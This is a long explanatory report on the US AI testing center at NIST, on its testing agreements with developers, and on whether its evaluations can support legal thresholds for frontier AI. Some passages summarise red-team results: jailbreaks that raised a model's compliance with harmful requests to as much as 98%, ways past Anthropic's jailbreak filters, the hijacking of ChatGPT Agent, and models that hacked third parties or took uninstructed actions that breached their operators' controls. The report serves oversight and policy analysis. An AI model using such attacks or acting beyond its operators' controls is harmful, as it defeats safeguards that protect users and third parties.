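# CAISI and NIST model evaluations as evidence for legal thresholds on frontier AI

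## What the center does and what a legal threshold is

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests advanced AI models. It tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, as well as Chinese models that anyone can download. Congress, state legislatures and federal agencies have begun to write rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each rule needs a legal threshold, which determines the models or developers it covers. Few public bodies in the United States measure what frontier models can do, so the people who set and revise these thresholds have reason to consult the center's findings and to ask how far they can rely on them.

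NIST is the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, keeps official time and works with industry on technical standards. It has no regulatory power over AI, so it cannot license a model, block its release or compel a company to hand one over. The center's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes both its agreements with developers and the standards as voluntary. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, analyzes and publishes the data, and then prescribes national safety standards. The center can test AI models, but prescribing safety standards for them falls to Congress, a state legislature, the president or an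 agency with rule-making power.

The center has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It stayed within NIST. It was almost certainly renamed CAISSI between 29 September and 12 October 2026. President Trump signed an order on 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and Reuters was using the center's new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

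The September 2026 order gave agencies no deadline for switching terms and applied the existing legal definition of AI to the new phrase, as Inside the Suits pointed out in *The government stops saying AI* (2026). "SI" in the center's recent documents therefore means the same as "AI" in the older ones.

The center does more than test models. NIST's list of the center's news includes a joint pre-deployment test (a test before a model's public release) with its British counterpart, assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, draft guidance on how to run tests, and an agreement to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy.

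### Two ways to draw the line

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known American example comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports covered their training activities, their protection of the finished model and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it.

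The appeal of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out in advance which side of it a model will fall on. For a standard language model a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data comes to about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 2023 line. Four trillion more tokens would carry it over. Nobody needs to run a test to know this. But nothing in particular happens to the model's abilities at that point either. Compute is an input, and the law uses it as a stand-in for what the model can do.

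A capability threshold is a level of ability that somebody has to demonstrate by testing. The current federal example comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026). In it, President Trump directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation, developers take part voluntarily, and NIST has only a consulting role.

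A threshold based on test results is tied much more closely to what worries lawmakers than a compute threshold is, but it is harder to administer. Someone must design the tests, get access to the model, run the tests properly and repeat the process for the next model. A developer also cannot be sure of the outcome until the model exists. A legislature can combine the two approaches by using compute as an easy first screen to choose which models to test.

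### How a capability test works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, with tasks and a rule for scoring them. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the center and published in October 2026. It has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, all of them "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

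Scale also examined whether models refused to answer. It expected more refusals as a question's risk rose and its benefit fell, but found no such relationship. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Lawmakers have to distinguish this finding about safeguards from the 67%, which measures knowledge, because a threshold based on refusals would pick out different models from one based on accuracy. A model may know a great deal but refuse to share it until someone finds a way around the refusal.

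The methods behind such tests are still developing. In NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers one common type of test, the center acknowledged that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge".

Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's best performance, including the choice of prompts and software tools, the computing budget and any extra tuning. If the task is to find a security flaw in a program, one tester might give the model the code and one chance to reply, while another might let it run the program, read the error messages and try again. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). The same model can therefore get different scores depending on how it is tested. A good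 score shows that a model can do at least this much, but a poor score may only show that the tester did not try hard enough. This is a problem for a legal threshold, because clearing a model means relying on poor scores.

A held-out benchmark is a test set that its makers keep from the public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have already seen a public test's questions and answers and score well by recalling them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said DualChem's data was held back because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

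Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Suppose 80 people without laboratory training try to plan a chemical synthesis, half with a model and half with only a search engine. If 12 of the 40 with the model succeed and 4 of the other 40 do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a threefold increase. Scale's researchers wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get in chemistry, but the accuracy figures for DualChem are models' scores on questions. These scores are only indirect evidence of uplift, since a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or could have found it in a textbook. The center has only recently published guidance on measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft open for comment until February 2027.

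### Four questions for anyone setting a threshold

Anyone who sets or revises a threshold needs evidence on four questions: whether the measured proxy tracks capability, where to set the threshold, which models cross it, and how soon the measurement will go out of date. A set of test results may provide strong evidence on one of these questions and almost none on the others.

Every threshold relies on a proxy, because nobody can measure "dangerous capability" directly. Training compute is clearly an imperfect one. Better training methods and data produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Test scores are a closer proxy, but answering questions about a synthesis is different from carrying one out, which also requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Evidence that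 test scores rise and fall with performance on the real task, across many models, would help lawmakers.

Even a perfect proxy would not settle where to set the threshold. A low threshold burdens developers whose models pose little danger, while a high one misses some dangerous models. Weighing these errors is a political judgment, and Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to make the policy decisions. Measurements can still supply points of reference. A score of 67% means little to a legislator without the score of a working chemist, or of a novice with a search engine, for comparison.

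Deciding which models cross the legal line requires testing each one, with access to it and serious elicitation, and being honest about the error in the result. If DualChem's 600 questions behave like a random sample of all the questions one might ask, the standard error of a 67% score is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of nearly 4 points either way. If the legal line were 65%, a model that scored 67% might well belong below it. This margin covers only the error from sampling questions. Differences in elicitation or in the version of the model tested can move a score much further. Compute thresholds are less subject to these errors, though a regulator still depends on the developer's own account of how it trained the model.

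A developer can replace an assessed model before lawmakers can revise a threshold based on it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the center assessed it. On 14 August, 59 days after that release, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so the assessment no longer covered the company's latest model. The comment period alone for the center's nonbinding draft guidance on uplift is 90 days, and statutes take longer to amend. A finding about one model is therefore a poor basis for a permanent numerical threshold, but a series of findings made the same way can show how fast models are approaching a threshold and how often it should be revisited.

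### Four senses of independence

Lawmakers who rely on test results will also ask whether the tester was independent. "Independent" can refer to four separate conditions, and the center can meet one while failing another.

One consideration is independence from the developer in access and resources. A developer can cut off a tester that needs its permission to reach a model, or its engineers and computers to run the tests. The center's agreements with American developers are voluntary, and its allocation is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. It is more independent when it tests the Chinese models whose weights (the trained parameters) are free to download, because it needs nobody's consent.

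A developer could give a tester full access to its model and still steer the tester toward tasks on which the model looks harmless. Independence from the developer's choice of tests means that somebody else decides what to measure and how. DualChem meets this standard fairly well, because Scale asked which areas of national security to begin with and the government chose chemistry. Scale has a commercial interest in the result, since its business is building tests and it hopes to build more for the government, but this differs from a model developer's interest in clearing its own product.

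The center is politically independent if elected officials and their appointees do not direct what it tests, concludes or releases. In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by ABC News fear the move could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Such a reporting line would give outsiders more reason to want to check the center's results, though it would not prove that anyone had changed them.

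People outside the center can check its results only if they can see the tasks, methods and scores and repeat the work. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt is not total, since the uplift draft came out in November. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by the following month, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy has a sound technical reason. A held-out benchmark produces trustworthy scores only while it stays out of circulation, but keeping it private also stops most people from verifying those scores. The center could ease this conflict by publishing its methods, error margins and a few sample questions, and by letting a second laboratory rerun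 the full test in confidence.

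## The testing agreements with AI developers

The center can test an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees. NIST has announced testing agreements with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The texts of the agreements are not public, so outsiders know their terms only from official announcements, a set of NIST slides and press reports.

### The legal form

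The center relies mainly on two kinds of agreement. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first two MOUs with developers as not legally binding, which suggests that either company could stop sending models without breaching a contract. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is more formal and lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment or data for a research project.

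According to slides NIST prepared for its advisory committee, dated 27 March 2026, CAISI gets models to test through memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with developers (NIST, 2026). Through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and related data agreements, it gets test material, including private benchmarks, and company data that help it track how AI use is spreading. Partners in the CRADAs and data agreements include Scale AI, RAND, universities, and METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that build evaluations.

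A developer that agrees to testing does not necessarily choose the test questions, because the tests and the models come from different sources. This gives the center some independence in choosing tests, but not in getting access to the models.

### From two developers to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The institute said in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that it would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. At the time, California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024).

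The center later renegotiated both agreements. NIST disclosed this on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said that the new terms reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It did not say which terms had changed. It also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails.

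In June 2026 the administration was emailing Meta to press it to submit its most capable models, and Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that Meta was still negotiating with the Commerce Department. Hale (2026) ran under the headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

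Neither Meta nor NIST appears to have announced a signed agreement since. This is weak evidence that none exists, because in its March 2026 slides NIST counted "3 MOUs with Frontier labs" when it had announced only two. A third developer may have signed without an announcement, or the figure may include something else, since the same entry also covers the British institute and the agency that buys goods and services for the federal government.

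Meta did sign a different document. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had begun thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. President Trump described the companies as "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Signing the accord does not amount to giving the center a model to test, and the two lists of companies differ:

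| Company | Testing agreement with the center | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not among the six signatories |
| Meta | None announced | Signed |
| Nvidia | None announced | Signed |

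### What the center can do with a model

Besides early access, developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST said in May 2026. Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses 70 of 100 questions about chemical weapons and answers 25 of the other 30 correctly, but answers 80 correctly with them off. A tester who saw only the safeguarded version would record a score of 25, even though anyone who stole the model or got around its refusals could use the capabilities behind the score of 80. A capability threshold should therefore be applied to the higher score. However, developers may not always supply models of this kind, and outsiders cannot tell which of the center's tests used one.

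The developers also waive their terms of service, according to NIST's slides. The waiver lets the center probe a model for security flaws and jailbreak it, which means tricking it into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. An ordinary customer who tried this could lose their account.

Testing continues after release. A developer may change a model between the test and the launch, or give it new tools later, and users find new jailbreaks. Pre-deployment tests give lawmakers an early warning, but later tests are better evidence about the product people use.

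The 2026 agreements also cover testing in classified settings. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models would undergo such tests, while NIST said only that the agreements "support" them. These tests are hard to arrange because a government expert cannot type a secret question about weapon design into a company's ordinary servers, and a company does not want copies of its most valuable model leaving its control. Running the model on a secure government system protects the question but makes it harder for the company to keep control of the model.

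The center is looking for technical ways around this. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing securely across organizations. In principle, such software could let a tester run private questions on a private model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

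NIST gives CAISI the lead only on "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, so other agencies may control the most sensitive results.

### What remains secret

A lawmaker would want to read the missing terms before relying on the results. For example, the announcements do not specify how many days the center has with a model before release. Under a separate process, Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model. A team with three days can run automated question sets but would struggle to build custom tools, let a model attempt long tasks many times, or bring in outside specialists, so low scores from its tests would deserve less trust.

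The public descriptions of the agreements also don't oblige a developer to delay a release or fix a flaw after a bad result. They refer to feedback and "voluntary product improvements". The government's practices for accidents are voluntary too. In October 2026 the center at NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten practices, including notifying the government, for cases in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that breach its operator's controls.

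It is also unclear who may publish evaluation results, and whether a developer can veto publication or only ask the center to remove trade secrets. The March slides describe "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and testing methods, which suggests that confidentiality is the normal arrangement. If developers can veto reports, the published ones will tend to be those they find acceptable, and a legislature reading them would get too favorable a picture.

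*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the wider federal process also remained confidential. Jake Taylor, who is credited with establishing the center and now runs a company, Axiomatic AI, argued that month in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly opposed accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Some of the center's test questions have to stay secret, for the reasons already given. That is a poor reason to withhold the agreements themselves, because disclosing a notice period or a publication clause would not help anyone build a weapon or cheat on a test.

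### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The center has published only a handful of assessments of named models, including joint work with the British institute and reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Even if it had published ten by then, which is probably too high an estimate, three-quarters of its evaluations would remain unpublished.

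The share of evaluations that have been published can't be calculated exactly because NIST did not define what counts as an evaluation. Forty could mean 40 models, or far fewer models with separate tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The wording also suggests that the count covers only work under the agreements with developers. If so, the reports on Chinese models should be excluded from the comparison, because the center can download those models without permission, and the published share is even smaller.

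The published reports are also an unrepresentative selection. In the parts of the AI Action Plan that NIST quoted in its slides, the White House told it to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations that check Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The quoted instruction on national security evaluations is to build, maintain and update them, and does not mention publishing. A state legislator researching what the best American models can do will therefore find that the center has published more about Chinese models.

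Companies sometimes disclose the results themselves. NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both published blog posts about the improvements they made after the center and its British counterpart found security problems in their systems. These posts are good evidence that the testing led to fixes, but much weaker evidence of how often the center finds serious problems, because a company has more reason to write about a flaw it has fixed than about one it hasn't.

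The unpublished evaluations may still be useful inside the government. One of the center's stated goals is to pass findings to national security agencies. An agency with access to all 40 evaluations could see how quickly scores had risen and set a threshold accordingly. Congress might obtain them in confidence, but a state legislature probably could not. Neither could publicly defend a threshold with evidence the public cannot see.

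### The TRAINS taskforce

The center shares the work of judging dangers with other federal agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend expertise and equipment, help develop tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

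NIST has not published a detailed division of labor, but the agencies' ordinary work suggests what each can add:

- **Department of Energy.** It brought ten of its national laboratories, including PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The department's weapons laboratories know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret and which steps are hard, so its experts can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.
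- **Department of Defense.** The NSA, which is part of the department, can compare a model's hacking with what skilled human operators do. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office knows how the military uses AI.
- **Department of Homeland Security.** CISA, which belongs to this department, helps to defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure, and can judge what a successful attack would disrupt.
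- **National Institutes of Health.** Its scientists can assess whether a biological procedure would work in a laboratory.

A chemistry or biology score is a better proxy for danger when someone who knows the real obstacles has chosen the questions. But much of that knowledge is classified, and the more accurately a test measures a secret danger, the less CAISI can say about the test in public.

The taskforce also does not settle which agency has final authority. The center chairs the taskforce and the NSA is a member, but the NSA's director designates covered frontier models.

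### What happens when a developer says no

A threshold based on these tests depends on the consent of the companies it is meant to regulate. Two months after reports that Meta was the last holdout, Taylor listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose systems had hacked third parties during testing. Meta therefore had a model with the kind of ability the government wants to measure, but no known testing agreement.

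The need for a company's consent can affect the evidence even when the company agrees to testing. The developer may still influence when the center receives the model, which version it receives and how far the safeguards are lowered. The center will also want access to the company's next model, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, but with so few reports available, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it had.

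Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that developers have their own good reasons to cooperate. Private companies normally lack access to classified knowledge about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers, so the government can find dangers that their staff would miss. In 2024, Anthropic's Jack Clark praised the institute's "wide expertise," according to Reuters. The fixes that followed the center's security work show that the benefit is real. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft gave another reason, the need to build trust and confidence in advanced AI.

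The reply explains well why five companies signed, but their past cooperation is little evidence of how developers would behave under a future law. So far, a bad result has led to private advice. Under a capability threshold, the same result could bring audits, delays or liability, and a company that welcomes free expert advice may not welcome a test that can trigger regulation.

Political pressure has probably played a part as well. SC Media reported in 2024, when California was considering its own rules, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted testing to happen at the national level. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would have required developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the order President Trump signed in June was voluntary. Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Such pressure can secure access that a company would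 otherwise refuse, but it can also disappear with a change of president or priorities, so a permanent statute should not rely on it.

When a developer refuses, the center can test its models only after release. If the company releases a model's weights, the center can download and test them. If the company sells access online, the center can test the model as a customer, but with the safeguards on and without the waiver that allows jailbreaking. The center learns nothing about models that the company keeps for internal use.

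Congress could discourage developers from refusing tests by writing a law that covers every model above a compute threshold unless a test shows that its capabilities are low. If the law covered only models that the center had tested and found dangerous, a developer could escape it by declining the test. Developers seeking an exemption would have a reason to want low scores, so the law would need to guarantee the center enough time, a version of the model without safeguards, and the right to reject a test that the developer had hampered.

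## Tests of American models before release

The center has published full results for only two American models that it tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It tested both in late 2024, when it was still US AISI, jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Current models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. The method is more relevant, because a law that used pre-release tests to apply its threshold would probably depend on a similar one.

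### How the institutes tested the models

Anthropic released the new Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their findings on it four weeks later. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their findings on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released it. Each developer saw initial findings before releasing its model, but the public did not. The institutes said only that they had "a limited period of access" to each model, so readers can't tell how long they had.

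Staff first tried each model on practice tasks, looked for faults in their own software, and adjusted the prompts and tools. Then they ran the full tests. Some faults remained with o1, so they went back to the practice tasks and ran everything a second time.

In most tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. At each step, the testers' program sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of its work so far. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. This continued until the model finished or used up its budget. In the center's cyber tests, each model had ten attempts at every task and 100 messages per attempt.

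The institutes also tested models on the market to see how much a new release would add to what people could already use. They compared the new Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and then compared o1 with all four, although not every test included every model.

### What the models could do

The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The center used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and experts rated their difficulty. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years in the field.

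To test how well models can do AI development, the center used MLAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to make a machine learning model better or faster. A score of 0% means the agent made no improvement, and 100% means it matched the best human result. The British institute set its own tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning.

| Test | New Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
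|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cybench, average over single attempts | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| British cyber tasks, non-expert level (ten attempts) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British cyber tasks, apprentice level (ten attempts) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
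| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British machine learning tasks | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The ± figures are one standard error, and they are large because the task sets are small. On Cybench, the gap between the new Sonnet and the best comparison model was smaller than the measurement error.

Even o1's ten-point lead on Cybench is uncertain. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the new Sonnet solved 14, all of which o1 also solved. If the two models were equally able, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that one of them solved all four challenges on which they differed. The result suggests an improvement, but it would be weak support for a legal finding that o1 was above a threshold and Sonnet below it.

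The institutes reported two values for o1 at apprentice level, 46% in their summary and 36% in their detailed results. There were only 13 tasks at that level, so each is worth nearly 8 points and the gap is little more than one task. They also reported two values for the new Sonnet's best rival on MLAgentBench, 48% in the summary and 46.2% in the detailed results. Slips like these matter little in research, but a developer facing legal duties because of a score would contest them.

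Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge. No model in either test solved any of the 16 challenges that took the first team more than 75 minutes. The testers called these times only a rough guide to human ability, because the competitions differed in team size and other conditions.

In biology, the center used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical research skills, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. The new Sonnet did worse than the experts at designing cloning procedures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures. It did about as well at reading tables and, with software tools, slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. o1 matched the experts only on tables. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

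These biology scores are a poor basis for a threshold. When the center made 200 of the sequence questions open-ended, o1 and most of the other models generally did worse, probably because a list of answers helps a model rule out wrong ones. The questions also covered ordinary research, not weapons, and the center remained "uncertain" how o1's abilities translated into real-world risk. It recommended uplift studies in which people carry out laboratory work.

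### How much the setup mattered

The center tested three of o1's comparison models on MLAgentBench in both November and December, and their scores show how much a result can move when testers change their setup. The older Sonnet fell from 46% to 30%, and the new Sonnet fell from 57% to 49%. GPT-4o's published average hardly changed, from 22.5% to 23.6%, although its November scores on the individual tasks average about 34%. For the December round, the center raised the limit on messages from 60 to 100, capped each attempt at two hours of tool time, and changed the rules for submitting an answer. Its detailed December results also cover eight tasks instead of nine, but the missing task explains little of the Sonnets' decline, since their November averages without it are 44% and 58%.

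The older Sonnet was the same public version both times, so its 14-point drop on the same eight tasks must have come from the test setup and chance. A legal threshold of 40% would have covered the model in November and exempted it in December.

Extra attempts had an even larger effect. o1 averaged 48% on MLAgentBench, but 81% when the center counted only the best of ten attempts at each task. On the cloning questions, o1 matched the human experts when the center took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. If a statute named a benchmark and a score but not the number of attempts, the tester's choice of that number could determine whether a model met the threshold.

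The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but the problem probably still hurt its performance. On one set of British tasks involving faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The testers warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

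Both institutes also reported other limits. They spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a human to do it. The British institute tried only one agent design and said that, given the time constraints, it could not assess "the ceiling of capabilities for o1". Both institutes said that nobody should read their results as a judgment that a model was safe to release, so an agency that treated a low score on these tests as clearance would be ignoring their instructions.

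### Safeguards, and the security work of 2025

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The center sent the model harmful requests and had another AI model rate how helpful the replies were, from 1 to 5. Staff had first checked the other model's ratings against 50 they made by hand. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the replies got the lowest rating, but with any one of four jailbreaks, at least half got a 4 or 5.

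The British institute reused a jailbreak it had built for the previous Sonnet. With it, the new model complied with 78% of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. The jailbreak barely affected the model's ability, with accuracy on a difficult science test going from 60.6% to 60.1%. These effects are far larger than the measurement error, and two teams found them separately, so this is the firmest result in either round. At least for that model, lawmakers had good reason not to treat refusals as a limit on what a determined user could get.

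By 2025 the work had moved from measuring safeguards to repairing them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. The center first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

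The center used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked but tested attacks on the released product, so this was a success for continued testing rather than pre-deployment testing. In the same account, OpenAI credits the British institute alone with testing its safeguards against biological misuse. That work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, after which OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its monitoring software.

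The center and the British institute also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways to get past early versions of these filters, including false context and disguised requests. Government testers also built a system that automatically improved its own attacks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of others. In one case it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped one attack but not similar ones.

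Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and live scores from the filters. Few outside attackers would have so much help, so the testers' success does not show how easily a criminal could do the same. Anthropic did not separate CAISI's discoveries from the British institute's. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' posts and gave no findings of its own.

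A legislature could reasonably cite these cases to support a rule that developers must give outside testers access and fix the flaws they find. The cases are of little use for setting a numerical threshold, because neither company said how many attacks failed or how many hours the testers spent. Without those figures, nobody can compare the security of different models.

### The joint exercise of 2026

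In October and November 2024, the institutes and their Singapore counterpart also ran three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. According to NIST, the aim was to learn how to test jointly rather than to produce new results.

In 2026 NIST listed another joint British and American evaluation among the center's news. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it was not a pre-release test of an American model either. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's deadline for making the weights public. They updated the page on 12 August.

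The exercise had two main parts. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets. The other part, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

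Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the full route in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

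One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, but it proves that the model can complete the route. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate way in.

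The comparison figures may be the most valuable part for American lawmakers, because the institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Public evidence of what these models can do without those safeguards is rare. But the main American figures are averages over a group of leading models, so they can't be used to determine whether any particular model crosses a legal threshold.

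### Mentions in the developers' own documents

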